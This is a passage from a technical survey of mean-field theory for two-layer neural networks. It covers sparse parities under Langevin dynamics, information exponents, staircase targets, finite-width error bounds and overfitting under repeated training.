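The inputs are m blocks of m² bits. Each target has one rule per block, which requires certain bits to be 0 and others to be 1, and the label is positive if at least one block satisfies its rule. A two-layer ReLU network learns these targets under any input distribution in time at most exp(O(m^(2/3) log²(m/ε))), where ε is the allowed error. Linear predictors on a fixed set of features need at least 2^(cm) features to represent all the targets, for some constant c > 0. For fixed ε, this number exceeds any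 fixed power of the network's running time once m is large enough.

Training takes one step on the hidden layer and then fits the output layer. The hidden-layer step uses only the sign of each gradient, so weights with a nonzero gradient move by one, however small the gradient is. Neurons can therefore learn features even though their initial output weights shrink like one over the square root of the width, as they do under kernel scaling. A few neurons happen to count how many bits in a block have particular values, and the output layer combines these counts to approximate the rules. The network has to be very wide for enough such neurons to appear.

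Barzilai's result concerns running time and the number of features. It doesn't show that fixed features need more examples, because a class of targets can require a huge number of fixed features and still be learnable from few examples by a method with unlimited computing time.

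## Sparse parities learned by noisy gradient descent

In the quartic problem, the target's quadratic part starts the neurons moving in the right direction. A parity of k ≥ 3 inputs gives no such early signal because it is uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree below k. Kernel methods need order dᵏ examples to learn it. Suzuki, Wu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Feature learning via mean-field Langevin dynamics* that a mean-field network trained with random noise added to its weights can learn it from order d examples for any fixed k. However, the number of training steps in their guarantee grows exponentially with d.

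### Gradient descent with noise and weight decay

Mean-field Langevin dynamics changes gradient descent in two ways. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, and each step adds a small Gaussian random number to every weight. Training uses all n examples at every step. With labels yⱼ = ±1 and a loss ℓ(u) that depends on u = yf(x), such as the logistic loss, the function

Ψ(θ; ρ) = (1/n) Σⱼ ℓ′(yⱼ f(xⱼ)) yⱼ φ(xⱼ; θ)

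plays the same role as in the noiseless equation. It measures how the training loss L(ρ) would change if we added a small share of neurons with weights θ. Each neuron then follows the update

θᵢ ← θᵢ − ε[∇Ψ(θᵢ; ρ) + 2λrθᵢ] + √(2λε) ξᵢ,

where ξᵢ is a fresh vector of standard Gaussian numbers, λ sets the noise level and λr the strength of weight decay.

The noise accumulates like a random walk, and on its own it would spread each weight by √(2λt) after time t. In the limiting equation it appears as a diffusion term, the last term in

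∂ρₜ/∂t = ∇·(ρₜ ∇[Ψ(θ; ρₜ) + λr|θ|²]) + λΔρₜ,

where Δ is the sum of the second derivatives. Diffusion carries neurons from crowded regions into empty ones. They can therefore cross gaps that would stop them under noiseless training, although this may take a very long time.

The equation is a gradient flow in Wasserstein distance for the free energy

F(ρ) = L(ρ) + λr ∫ |θ|² ρ(θ) dθ + λ ∫ ρ(θ) log ρ(θ) dθ.

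The last integral is the negative of the entropy, so this term favours distributions that are spread out. In physics, free energy is energy minus temperature times entropy, and λ corresponds to the temperature. Up to a constant, the last two terms equal λ KL(ρ‖ν), where ν is a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance 1/(2r), and

KL(ρ‖ν) = ∫ ρ log(ρ/ν) dθ

is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when ρ = ν and grows as ρ concentrates where ν has little mass.

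The free energy has only one minimizer. The loss is convex in ρ, and the entropy term is strictly convex, so the half-and-half mixture of two different minimizers would have a lower free energy than either, which is impossible. The loss alone gives no such guarantee, because different neuron distributions can compute the same function. Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki (2022), in *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics*, build their analysis on the form of the minimizer:

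ρ\*(θ) ∝ exp(−[Ψ(θ; ρ\*) + λr|θ|²]/λ).

This density is positive everywhere and peaks where Ψ is low. The peaks get sharper as λ falls.

### The logarithmic Sobolev inequality

Let pₜ be the distribution we get by putting the current ρₜ in place of ρ\* on the right-hand side of that formula. During training, the free energy falls at the rate

dF/dt = −λ² ∫ ρₜ |∇ log(ρₜ/pₜ)|² dθ.

It stops falling only when ρₜ = pₜ, which happens only at the minimizer. We need a lower bound on the integral to determine how fast training gets there.

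A distribution p satisfies a logarithmic Sobolev inequality with constant α > 0 if, for every ρ,

KL(ρ‖p) ≤ (1/2α) ∫ ρ |∇ log(ρ/p)|² dθ.

For example, let p be a Gaussian with variance v and let ρ be the same Gaussian shifted by a distance a. The left side is a²/(2v) and the right side is a²/(2αv²), so the inequality holds when α is at most 1/v. For Gaussian p, α = 1/v works for every ρ. If p has two well-separated peaks, α is tiny. A distribution ρ that matches one peak and leaves out the other is far from p, yet log(ρ/p) is almost constant wherever ρ has mass, so the integral is close to zero.

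Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki use the convexity of the loss to show that λ KL(ρₜ‖pₜ) is at least F(ρₜ) − F(ρ\*). If every pₜ satisfies the inequality with the same α, then

dF/dt ≤ −2αλ² KL(ρₜ‖pₜ) ≤ −2αλ[F(ρₜ) − F(ρ\*)],

F(ρₜ) − F(ρ\*) ≤ e^(−2αλt) [F(ρ₀) − F(ρ\*)].

Chizat (2022), in *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, proved the same exponential convergence independently, and also proved convergence when the noise decreases slowly enough during training.

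The inequality also improves the approximation by finitely many neurons. Without noise, the general bound on the gap between a finite network and the limit grows like e^(KT). With noise, the pull towards a single minimizer damps the errors instead of letting them build up. Nitanda, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos for Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, show that the free energy per neuron of an N-neuron network exceeds F(ρ\*) by at most

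B/N + e^(−2αλt) × (the initial excess)

at every time t. The constant B depends on the largest output of a neuron and the smoothness of the loss. Real training with steps of finite size adds a further error, which shrinks with the step size. *Sharp propagation of chaos for mean field Langevin dynamics, control, and games* (2026) takes up the question of the best possible rate in N.

### Why order d examples are enough

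Suzuki and colleagues scale the inputs of the parity problem to ±1/√d. Each neuron computes A[tanh(w·x + b) + 2 tanh(c)]/3 with trainable w, b and c, so its output never exceeds the constant A in magnitude.

Norm-based bounds limit the size of the weights. Suzuki and colleagues instead limit how far the neuron distribution is from the Gaussian ν. They show that the networks with KL(ρ‖ν) ≤ M have Rademacher complexity

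Rad ≤ 2A√(M/n).

A short calculation explains the form of this bound. Let S(θ) be the correlation of one neuron with n random signs. For any β > 0, a standard inequality gives

∫ S dρ ≤ [KL(ρ‖ν) + log ∫ e^(βS) dν]/β.

Averaging over the signs bounds the logarithm by β²A²/(2n), so the complexity is at most M/β + βA²/(2n). Minimizing over β gives A√(2M/n). The network can correlate well with random signs only if its neurons concentrate on the few weight vectors that happen to fit those signs, and the limit M restricts this concentration.

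The bound applies to smooth distributions, because any finite set of neurons has infinite KL divergence from a Gaussian. A finite network generalizes well because its output is close to that of ρ\*. The number of neurons therefore affects how closely the network approximates ρ\*, but not how many examples are needed.

The remaining step is to find a distribution that computes the parity and is not too far from ν. The parity depends only on how many of the k relevant inputs are positive. Suzuki and colleagues use two groups of neurons for each possible count i. One group steps up when the count reaches i and the other steps down when it reaches i + 1, so together they respond only at i. Giving these responses the right signs produces the parity. Averaging over the k + 1 pairs of groups shrinks each response by a factor of about k, and setting A = k restores its size.

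Each group has a Gaussian distribution centred at a point where the k relevant weights have size about √d · log k. The factor √d offsets the input size of 1/√d. The squared distance of the centre from the origin is then of order k(log k)²d, and so is the KL divergence. The KL divergence therefore grows linearly in d for any fixed k, whereas a kernel method has to estimate about dᵏ/k! coefficients.

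For the penalty λ KL(ρ‖ν) not to outweigh the benefit of fitting the labels, λ has to be of order 1/(k(log k)²d). Let K be the KL divergence between the learned distribution and the best one for the population. Applying the Rademacher bound only to networks near the best one gives, roughly and for fixed k,

excess risk + λK ≤ C√(K/n) ≤ λK + C²/(4λn).

The λK terms cancel, which leaves an excess risk of order 1/(λn), or d/n. Using the same inequality differently gives K of order 1/(λ²n). K also bounds the difference between the two networks' outputs at every input, so with enough examples the learned network is correct on every input.

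| Number of examples n | Error on new inputs | Neurons and steps |
|---|---|---|
| Above order k²(log k)²d | Order k²(log k)²d/n | e^(O(k²(log k)²d)) |
| Above order k⁶(log k)⁴d² | Zero, with a failure probability exponentially small in n/d² | e^(O(k²(log k)²d)) |

The table leaves out some slowly growing logarithms. For k = 4 and d = 100, with all constants set to one, the first row gives an error of 1% at about 310,000 examples, compared with dᵏ = 100 million for a kernel. The second row requires about 150 million examples, so its guarantee of zero error improves on dᵏ only when d is larger.

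### The cost of low noise

Training reuses the same examples, so the exponential number of steps adds computation but not data. The exponential comes from α, which is at least re^(−4A/λ) if |Ψ| never exceeds A. With A = r = 1, the excess free energy falls by a factor of e in time 1/(2αλ), which is at most about 28,000 at λ = 0.4, 1.2 billion at λ = 0.2 and 10¹⁸ at λ = 0.1. These are upper bounds, but training does slow down exponentially on some problems. A neuron that has to cross a barrier of height h in Ψ needs a rare run of favourable noise, and the typical waiting time grows like e^(h/λ).

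In the parity problem, λ is of order 1/d, so the exponent is of order d. With the constants in the table set to one, e^(k²(log k)²d) is about 200 million for k = 2 and d = 10, and about 10⁸³ for k = 2 and d = 100.

Suzuki and colleagues reduce the computation somewhat by annealing, starting with a large λ and halving it in each round. For the logistic loss, |Ψ| is at most A times the training loss. The loss falls along with λ, so Ψ/λ stays bounded and α no longer depends on the final noise level. The bound on α still contains e^(−8A(M + 2)), where M is the KL divergence of a good solution, here of order k(log k)²d. For parities, λ only has to fall to about 1/M, so annealing leaves the exponent at the same order. It helps more when a problem requires much lower noise. *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics for Signed Measures via a Bilevel Approach* (Wang, Mousavi-Hosseini and Chizat, 2024) extends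 annealing to problems whose minimum loss is positive, where it quickly brings the loss within a fixed factor of that minimum.

The experiments needed far less computation than the theorem allows. Suzuki and colleagues trained networks with 2,000 neurons on parities of two inputs, with d from 5 to 150 and n from 50 to 2,000. They ran 10,000 steps with λ fixed at 0.1/d. Accuracy rose above chance once n exceeded a roughly constant multiple of d, and became almost perfect when n was about a constant multiple of d². The first threshold is better evidence of an advantage over kernel methods, because they also learn parities of two inputs from order d² examples. The experiment used a single width and no parities with k above 2, so it doesn't test independence from width or the claim about the exponent.

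Suzuki and colleagues compare their result with a two-phase method by Barak and colleagues, which needs more examples but much less computation. The method takes one gradient step on the hidden layer and then fits the output layer. Its error bound is of order d^((k+1)/2)/√n, so it needs on the order of d^(k+1) examples, but only a fixed number of neurons and a polynomial number of steps.

The required number of neurons has since fallen sharply. Earlier bounds that held at all times, including the one used for parities, had an error of order λ/(αN), which Nitanda, Lee and colleagues have reduced to B/N. In the example above with λ = 0.2, ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 required about 10 billion neurons under the old bound and requires about 100 under the new one. They point out that the parity result therefore no longer needs exponentially many neurons. Their bound on the largest gap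 between the outputs of the finite and infinite networks is of order √(d/(λN)), ignoring logarithms and the error left by incomplete training. With λ of order 1/d, the width must be well above d², which is large but feasible.

The number of steps remains exponential because α still appears in e^(−2αλt), though the bounds have improved here too. A 2024 bound by Chewi, Nitanda and Zhang has an exponent of order 1/(λ²λ′³) at low noise, where λ′ is the strength of weight decay, and the 2025 bound has one of order 1/(λλ′). With both parameters at 0.1, the exponent falls from about 100,000 to 100, but e^100 steps are still too many to run. Nitanda, Lee and colleagues describe an exponential slowdown at low noise as unavoidable in general.

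### Inputs with a lower effective dimension

In *Learning Multi-Index Models with Neural Networks via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and Erdogdu (2025) extend the result from parities to almost any target that depends on a fixed number of directions. They also replace d by an effective dimension,

d_eff = (total variance of the input) / (average variance along the relevant directions).

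If all directions have the same variance, d_eff = d. Suppose instead that d = 10,000 and one direction has 101 times the variance of each of the others. If the target depends only on that direction, d_eff is 100. If it depends only on one of the other directions, d_eff is 10,100, because the high-variance direction carries no information about the target.

The network uses a smooth, bounded version of the ReLU activation and has fixed output weights. The loss must have a bounded slope. Up to logarithmic factors, on the order of d_eff examples are enough to bring the risk close to the lowest achievable value. The numbers of neurons and steps are both of order d · e^(d_eff), with further logarithmic factors in the exponent. The method needs no information about which directions vary most.

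The number of examples needed depends on dimension in the same way for every sufficiently smooth target in this class, including targets for which ordinary gradient methods need a number of examples that grows as a high power of d. The exponential computation may be unavoidable for some of these targets. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues cite a lower bound implying that statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through noisy averages, need exponential computation to learn the hardest targets from order d examples.

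When d = 10,000, an effective dimension of 100 reduces the number of examples a hundredfold, but the running time is still exponential in d_eff, and e^100 is about 10⁴³. The running time becomes manageable in theory when d_eff is at most a power of log d, because it is then quasipolynomial (the exponential of a power of log d). This happens, for instance, if the variance of the input along its i-th principal direction and the squared overlap of that direction with the target both fall at least as fast as 1/i.

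### Weights on a sphere

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues obtain a polynomial running time by keeping each weight vector on the unit sphere. The curvature of a high-dimensional sphere helps noise spread the neurons quickly. Their bound becomes

α ≥ d − 2 − CK/λ,

where C is the largest slope of the loss and K now bounds the second derivatives of a neuron's output with respect to its weights, averaged over the data. If λ = 2CK/(d − 2), then α is at least (d − 2)/2. In flat space, the corresponding bound at a noise level of order 1/d is exponentially small.

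The noise still has to be low enough for the network to learn. If a good solution has KL divergence M from the uniform distribution on the sphere, reaching an error δ requires λ to be about δ/M. Both conditions can hold only if M is small compared with δd. Targets produced by neurons spread over nearly all directions can satisfy this.

Targets that depend on a fixed number of directions do not meet this condition. For example, the weight vectors whose overlap with a given direction is at least 0.5 make up only about e^(−0.14d) of the sphere, so moving all the neurons there requires a KL divergence of about 0.14d. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues note that their condition requires the number of relevant directions to grow with d, and they leave the fixed case open. Their proof of polynomial time also assumes infinite width and continuous training, although they expect finite widths and steps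 to add only a polynomial amount of computation.

*The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Shang, Wakayama and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the weights on a sphere but studies a fixed number of directions. The inputs are Gaussian, and the target is a weighted average of k neurons with the same activation function as the network. At the minimizer of the free energy, the squared error is of order d/n for one direction and kd/n for several, up to logarithms, which is the best possible rate. For several directions, the constant can worsen rapidly as k grows unless the directions are nearly perpendicular. Most neurons gather near the hidden directions, even though the entropy term penalizes concentration.

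These rates require λ to be at most of order 1/n, and the guaranteed training time is then exponential in n. Doubling the number of examples roughly halves the error but squares the exponential factor in the time. At λ = 0 the error bound still holds for the network that minimizes the training loss, but it is an open problem whether training reaches that network. The matching activation function also matters. For a different activation function, Shang and colleagues construct a single-index target that their network, which has no offsets or trainable output weights, fails to learn even with unlimited data.

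Outside mean-field networks, *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) uses enough noise that its dynamics stay close to pure random motion on the sphere instead of settling near a minimum. The average position over time reveals the hidden direction of a single-index target.

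## Targets that need long training

The number of examples is the training time t\* divided by the step size, so it is of order d only if t\* stays bounded as d grows. For many targets it doesn't, because the random initial weights lie close to a saddle point, where the gradient is nearly zero although the risk still falls in some directions. Training also takes longer when we want a very small error. In both cases, the general bound on the gap between a finite network and its limit soon becomes too large to be useful, because it grows like e^(KT) with the training time T.

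### The information exponent

*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) measures how flat the risk is near such a starting point. In one of its examples, a single neuron f(w·x) learns the target y = f(q·x) by one-pass training. The function f is known, the inputs are Gaussian, and w and q have length one. The population risk then depends only on the overlap s = q·w. Without label noise, three choices of f give the following risks.

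| f(z) | Population risk | Information exponent |
|---|---|---|
| z³ | 18(1 − s) + 12(1 − s³) | 1 |
| z² | 4(1 − s²) | 2 |
| z³ − 3z | 12(1 − s³) | 3 |

The information exponent k is the lowest positive power of the overlap s in the risk. All three risks are zero at s = 1, but a random weight vector starts with an overlap of about 1/√d, which is 0.018 at d = 3,000. At that overlap, the risk for z³ has a slope of about 18, and the risk for z³ − 3z has a slope of about 0.012. Subtracting 3z removes the part of z³ that correlates with the input itself, which supplied nearly all of the slope that turns the neuron toward the target direction. ReLU and sigmoid functions, like z³, have exponent 1.

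When the overlap s is near 0, gradient descent approximately follows ds/dt = s^(k−1), with constants set to one. Solving this gives the time T that s takes to grow from 1/√d to order one.

| Exponent k | Time T | T at d = 10,000 | Order of examples for one neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | d |
| 2 | ½ log d | 4.6 | d log d |
| 3 | √d | 100 | d² |
| 4 | d/2 | 5,000 | d³ |

The quartic target of Mahankali and colleagues behaves like the second row.

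For k ≥ 3, the number of examples grows faster than d times T, because the step size also has to shrink. Each example adds a random movement of about ε along q, so n examples add about ε√n. This has to stay below the initial overlap of 1/√d for the signal to outweigh the noise. Training also has to last long enough for nε to reach d^((k−2)/2). Together, these conditions require n to be at least of order d^(k−1). Ben Arous and colleagues prove that this order is correct up to logarithms.

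The experiment used d = 3,000, with 300,000 examples for z² and 90 million for z³ − 3z. Almost all of the examples were used to reach a noticeable overlap. Training that started from an overlap of 0.5 converged quickly for both functions. In theory, order d examples are enough from such a start, for every exponent. During the initial search, runs with the same settings took visibly different paths, so the population equation predicts a single neuron's early progress poorly.

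A single neuron can also fail to align fully with q if its activation function doesn't match the target. In an example from Ben Arous and colleagues, the risk is −s² + s⁴ plus a constant, so the neuron settles at s ≈ 0.71. Several neurons with different overlaps can fit such a target together, as in the quartic problem, but then we have to track the whole neuron distribution.

### Staircases

In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) worked out almost exactly which targets on Boolean inputs a mean-field network learns from order d examples. They consider targets that depend on a fixed number P of the d coordinates, each +1 or −1. A target is learnable if, for every desired error, there is a constant C such that Cd examples are enough at every width from C to e^d whenever d exceeds C. The training time must also stay bounded as d grows. The definition therefore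 requires a number of examples that does not depend on width within this range, although the step sizes and other settings may change from case to case.

Compare the targets x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and x₁x₂x₃. Any method with fixed features needs at least order d³ examples for either. To see what a network does, follow one neuron's weights u₁, u₂ and u₃ on the three relevant inputs. They start at size 1/√d, which tends to zero as d grows. Ignoring the network's own output and the irrelevant inputs, they obey

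duᵢ/dt = a E[y xᵢ σ′(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + u₃x₃)],

where a is the output weight. For the sum of three terms, the weights start moving one after another:

- y x₁ = 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃. The constant 1 gives u₁ a push even when all the weights are zero, so u₁ grows like t.
- y x₂ contains x₁, whose average against σ′ is proportional to u₁. Once u₁ has moved, u₂ grows like t².
- y x₃ contains x₁x₂, whose average is proportional to u₁u₂, so u₃ grows like t⁴.

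All three weights reach a useful size in a time that doesn't depend on d. For the parity x₁x₂x₃ alone, u₁ moves at a speed proportional to u₂u₃, and likewise for the other two weights. If all three start at zero, none of them ever moves. In a finite dimension they start at about 1/√d and move at a speed of about 1/d, so the parity can still be learned, but escaping from near zero takes a time of order √d, as for an information exponent of 3.

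Abbe and colleagues state the general rule as the merged-staircase property. A target that is a sum of products of inputs has this property if we can order the products so that each one contains at most one input that hasn't appeared in the earlier ones.

| Target | Merged staircase? |
|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ | Yes |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | Yes |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | No, the second product brings in two new inputs |
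| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ | No, the last product brings in two new inputs |

The property is necessary because, without it, the weights on some relevant inputs stay at zero in the limit, and the network doesn't learn any product that contains those inputs. Adding neurons doesn't help, because these weights stay at zero in every neuron.

It is also sufficient for almost every choice of coefficients. The exceptions come from symmetry. The target x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ has the property, but swapping inputs 1 and 3 with inputs 2 and 4 leaves it unchanged. Each neuron then keeps u₁ = u₂ and u₃ = u₄ in the limit, so the network gives x₁x₃ and x₂x₃ the same coefficient, although only x₁x₃ appears in the target.

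The proof of sufficiency uses a two-stage procedure that trains the hidden layer briefly and then only the output layer. The second stage is a kernel regression on the 2^P combinations of relevant input values, and it succeeds if the first stage has made these combinations distinguishable. For general staircases, the main theorem uses an activation function that equals (1 + z)^L near zero, with L = 2^(8P), which is about 17 million for P = 3. For simple staircases such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, any sufficiently smooth activation function works if its value and first P derivatives at zero are nonzero.

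In a simulation, Abbe and colleagues trained both layers together on a staircase of four products, with d = N = 100 and a shifted sigmoid. The network learned the products in order of degree, and the limiting equation tracked the network until it had learned the target. They tested only one width, so the simulation supports the equation more than the claim about widths up to e^d. Their error bound also contains the factor e^(KT⁷), which is harmless for a fixed T but rules out applying the bound to the parity.

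### Learning one degree at a time

Targets with continuous inputs can show a similar sequence. In *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks*, Berthier, Montanari and Zhou (2024) studied single-index targets with Gaussian inputs. Let r be the hidden layer's step size divided by the output layer's. They propose that when r is small, so the output weights learn much faster than the hidden ones, the network learns the constant part of the target at a time of order r, the linear part at order √r log(1/r), and the part of degree ℓ ≥ 2 at order r^(1/(2ℓ)).

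With r = 10⁻⁸ and constants set to one, the network learns the quadratic part at time 0.01, the cubic part at 0.046 and the quartic part at 0.1. The risk drops quickly at each of these times and stays almost flat between them, so a flat stretch is weak evidence that training has finished.

None of these times grows with d, so order d examples are enough for any fixed degree ℓ, compared with order d^ℓ under kernel scaling. Learning the linear part turns the neurons towards the hidden direction, and the network can then use that alignment to learn the higher degrees. If the activation function lacks a degree, the network never learns the part of the target with that degree. The proposed order of learning fails if the target has neither a constant nor a linear part, and Berthier and colleagues expect that it may fail whenever the target lacks an intermediate degree. They prove the order only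 in special cases and support the rest with heuristic calculations and numerical solutions.

### The width that long training seems to require

When T grows with d, the general bound is useful only if e^(KT)/√N is small. With K = 1, N must exceed e^(2T).

For an information exponent of 2, T = ½ log d and the required width is about d. A different K changes the power of d, but the width stays polynomial. For an exponent of 3, T is about √d and the required width is e^(2√d), or roughly 10⁸⁷ at d = 10,000. For an exponent of 4, the required width at the same d is about 10⁴³⁴³.

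No real network is that wide, but the bound doesn't prove that this width is necessary. It assumes that every neuron's error grows at the fastest possible rate throughout training. Noise in the updates can remove the exponential factor from the width, but for sparse parities the number of steps then has an exponential factor instead. Glasgow and colleagues therefore looked for a better estimate without noise by tracking how each neuron drifts from its counterpart in the coupling argument.

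Let Δᵢ be the difference between neuron i and its twin. Up to smaller terms and a constant factor in the speed of time,

dΔᵢ/dt = DᵢΔᵢ − (1/N) Σⱼ HᵢⱼΔⱼ + eᵢ.

The term with Dᵢ amplifies the difference where Ψ curves downwards at the neuron's position, because two nearby neurons there move apart, and shrinks it where Ψ curves upwards. The term with Hᵢⱼ damps the neurons' differences when they add up to a change in the output, because the error then changes too and gradient descent counteracts the change in output. The source term eᵢ comes from having finitely many neurons and examples, and is of order 1/√N + 1/√n, ignoring powers of d and logarithms.

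### Slow neurons amplify errors slowly

The amplification near a saddle is much weaker than the general bound allows. Suppose a neuron's overlap obeys ds/dt = s^(k−1), and a second neuron starts a tiny distance δ away. Then

dδ/dt = (k − 1)s^(k−2) δ.

Since s grows at the relative rate s^(k−2), δ grows in proportion to s^(k−1). As s rises from 1/√d to 1, δ grows by a factor of d^((k−1)/2), however long this takes. For k = 4 and d = 100, the factor is 1,000. With K = 1 and T = 50, the general bound would give a factor of about 5 × 10²¹.

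This calculation ignores interactions between neurons, which could also amplify the error. One neuron might amplify its error as it leaves the saddle, then pass it to a neuron that leaves later and amplifies it again. After many such exchanges the error could be exponentially large, even if no single neuron amplified it much. Glasgow and colleagues rule this out for single-index targets with a high exponent. The neurons point in widely different directions until they approach q, so they affect each other only weakly, and their escape times are spread over the whole training period. Near q, Ψ curves upwards, which shrinks the remaining differences.

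The theorem covers exponents k ≥ 4 when the network uses the same activation function as the target, its weights stay on the unit sphere and it has no trainable output weights. The activation must also be an even polynomial with no negative coefficients when written in Hermite polynomials, the standard orthogonal polynomials for Gaussian inputs. If N ≥ d^(13k) and n ≥ d^(11k), the network follows the mean-field limit until it has learned the target to any fixed error. This was the first polynomial guarantee for such long training in this setting.

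With k = 4, the theorem requires d⁵² neurons and d⁴⁴ examples, whereas a single neuron needs only about d³ examples in one pass. A kernel method needs order d^ℓ examples for a polynomial of degree ℓ, so the result shows an advantage over kernels only for degrees above about 44. The theorem shows that the width need not be exponential, but it doesn't determine how many neurons are needed in practice.

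Simulations suggest that much smaller networks are enough. Glasgow and colleagues trained networks of different widths alongside a much wider one that contained the same starting neurons. They chose examples in the hope of finding a failure, including targets outside the theorem such as a four-input parity, a staircase and a single-index target with a mismatched activation function. In every case, once the network was wide enough, the mean squared difference between its output and the much wider network's output fell at least as fast as 1/N.

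The restriction to the sphere matters because, if the weights can grow without limit and the activation function is homogeneous, the infinite network can learn faster than any network of practical size. A fraction of roughly e^(−d^((k−2)/k)) of its neurons start with an unusually large overlap. These neurons grow exponentially until they dominate the output, and the network learns the target after a time of order d^((k−2)/k) instead of d^((k−2)/2). For k = 4 and d = 10,000, that is 100 instead of 10,000. The fraction is then about e^(−100), or one neuron in 10⁴³, so a real network almost certainly has none of them. This can also happen if the output weights train without limit. In these cases, the limit describes a network too wide to build, and the training time depends on width.

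### When a small error takes a long time

Even after the neurons have left the saddle, reaching a very small error can take a long time. *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (Glasgow and Bruna, 2026) gives a condition under which the gap between the finite and infinite networks stays small at all times. The condition depends on how fast the infinite network learns.

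Recall that Ψ is the average of the error f(x) − y times a neuron's contribution. Its curvature is the average of the error times the second derivative of that contribution. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the amplification rate is therefore at most C√L(t), where L(t) is the infinite network's excess risk, meaning its risk minus the part due to label noise. As the network learns, it amplifies errors less. Since the damping term never increases the overall size of the differences, the total amplification up to time T is at most e^(CS), with

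S = ∫₀ᵀ √L(t) dt.

| Excess risk L(t) | S | Amplification at T = 10,000 if C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1 + t)⁻⁴ | At most 1 | At most 2.7 |
| (1 + t)⁻³ | At most 2 | At most 7.4 |
| (1 + t)⁻² | log(1 + T) | 10,000 |
| (1 + t)⁻¹ | About 2√T | 10⁸⁶ |

If the excess risk falls faster than t⁻², S stays finite however long training lasts.

This still leaves the source term, which keeps pushing the neurons away from their twins and could make the differences grow in proportion to t. Glasgow and Bruna get around this by bounding the gap between the outputs instead of the distance between the neurons. Take a single direction in which the damping has strength λ, so that the difference X obeys

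dX/dt = −λX + e.

The source and the damping both act through the network's output, which limits e to about √(λ/N). X can therefore grow to 1/√(λN), which is large when λ is tiny. But neurons can drift far only in directions that barely affect the output, because a difference of X creates a squared gap between the outputs of only λX², which never exceeds 1/N. With N = 10,000 and λ = 0.0001, a neuron can drift one unit from its twin while the squared gap stays within 0.0001.

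The terms left out of the equation are under control only until a time of about (N/d)^(1/6). After that, a simpler argument takes over. With exact gradients, gradient flow never raises the finite network's risk, so both networks keep at least the accuracy they had at that time, and their outputs can't be far apart. If L(t) falls like t^(−c) with c > 2, the squared gap at every time is at most of order

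(d/N)^(min(c, 6)/6),

up to logarithms and a constant. For c = 3 the gap falls like 1/√N, and for c ≥ 6 it falls like 1/N, the rate for an average of independent neurons. At exactly c = 2 there is still a bound, but with a smaller power that depends on C.

The constant is far too large for practical use. The width must exceed d by a factor that includes e^(20C(B + c/(c−2))), where B is the waiting time before the risk starts to fall quickly. With C and B at their smallest allowed value of 1 and c = 4, this is e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶. If B is of order log d, the factor is a power of d, so the result covers targets with an information exponent of 2 if their risk then falls fast enough. If B is a power of d, the factor is exponential in that power.

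Glasgow and Bruna extend the result to training on a fixed set of n examples with steps of size η. This adds terms of order (d/n)^(1/4) and √η to the bound on the squared gap, again up to constants and logarithms. Neither term contains N, so the guarantee doesn't require more examples for a wider network. Ignoring constants, reducing the term with n to 0.1 takes about 10,000d examples at any sufficient width. So if the infinite network's excess risk falls faster than t⁻² after a waiting time of at most order log d, a finite network reaches any excess risk ε with numbers of neurons, examples and steps that are polynomial in d and 1/ε.

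To test whether this speed is realistic, they trained both layers of a ReLU network with 32,768 neurons on single-index targets of varying smoothness, up to time 512. S levelled off for every target with d = 128, and for all but the roughest with d = 2. For a closely related two-dimensional problem, earlier theory predicts that L(t) falls like t^(−(γ+1)) near the solution, where γ measures the smoothness of the target's neuron distribution. The roughest target has γ = 1, which gives the critical rate t⁻². In another set of two-dimensional examples, the condition failed for a target with a singular neuron distribution, although the infinite network still learned that target. These experiments support the assumption about speed, but they used ReLU neurons, which the theorem excludes, and didn't measure how the gap changes with width.

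### Targets that remain outside

The theorem of Glasgow and colleagues allows waiting times that grow like a power of d, but requires the target to consist of finitely many neurons arranged symmetrically, with the same activation function as the network. The theorem of Glasgow and Bruna allows continuous distributions of neurons, but requires short waiting times and fast convergence. Neither theorem covers a target with both a long waiting time and a continuous distribution of neurons.

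The 2026 theorem does not cover z³ − 3z because its exponent of 3 makes the training time too long, and the 2025 theorem does not cover it because it is odd. If the output weights are fixed, neurons that start with a negative overlap move towards s = 0 instead of q, so about half of the neurons can get stuck.

Slow convergence is probably the more common problem in practice. Glasgow and Bruna note that the power laws observed in large neural networks are often slower than t⁻². If the excess risk falls like 1/t, reaching 0.01 takes a time of about 100, and the bound on the amplification is about e^(20C). Reaching 0.0001 raises the bound to about e^(200C). Nobody has shown that networks of moderate width leave the limiting path in such cases. Glasgow and Bruna leave open whether a better proof could remove the condition or a counterexample exists.

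## Repeated passes over noisy data

A wide network that keeps training on the same examples eventually fits the noise in their labels. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) works out when this happens for a single-index target. If the output weights start small, the network learns the target long before it fits the noise. If training then continues until the training error is zero, the network loses much of what it had learned.

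### The set-up

The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors, and each label is φ(q·x) plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ. The network has the mean-field prefactor:

f(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x), with |wᵢ| = 1.

The hidden weights start in random directions, and all the output weights start at the same value a₀. Training follows the gradient of the training error in continuous time and uses all n examples throughout.

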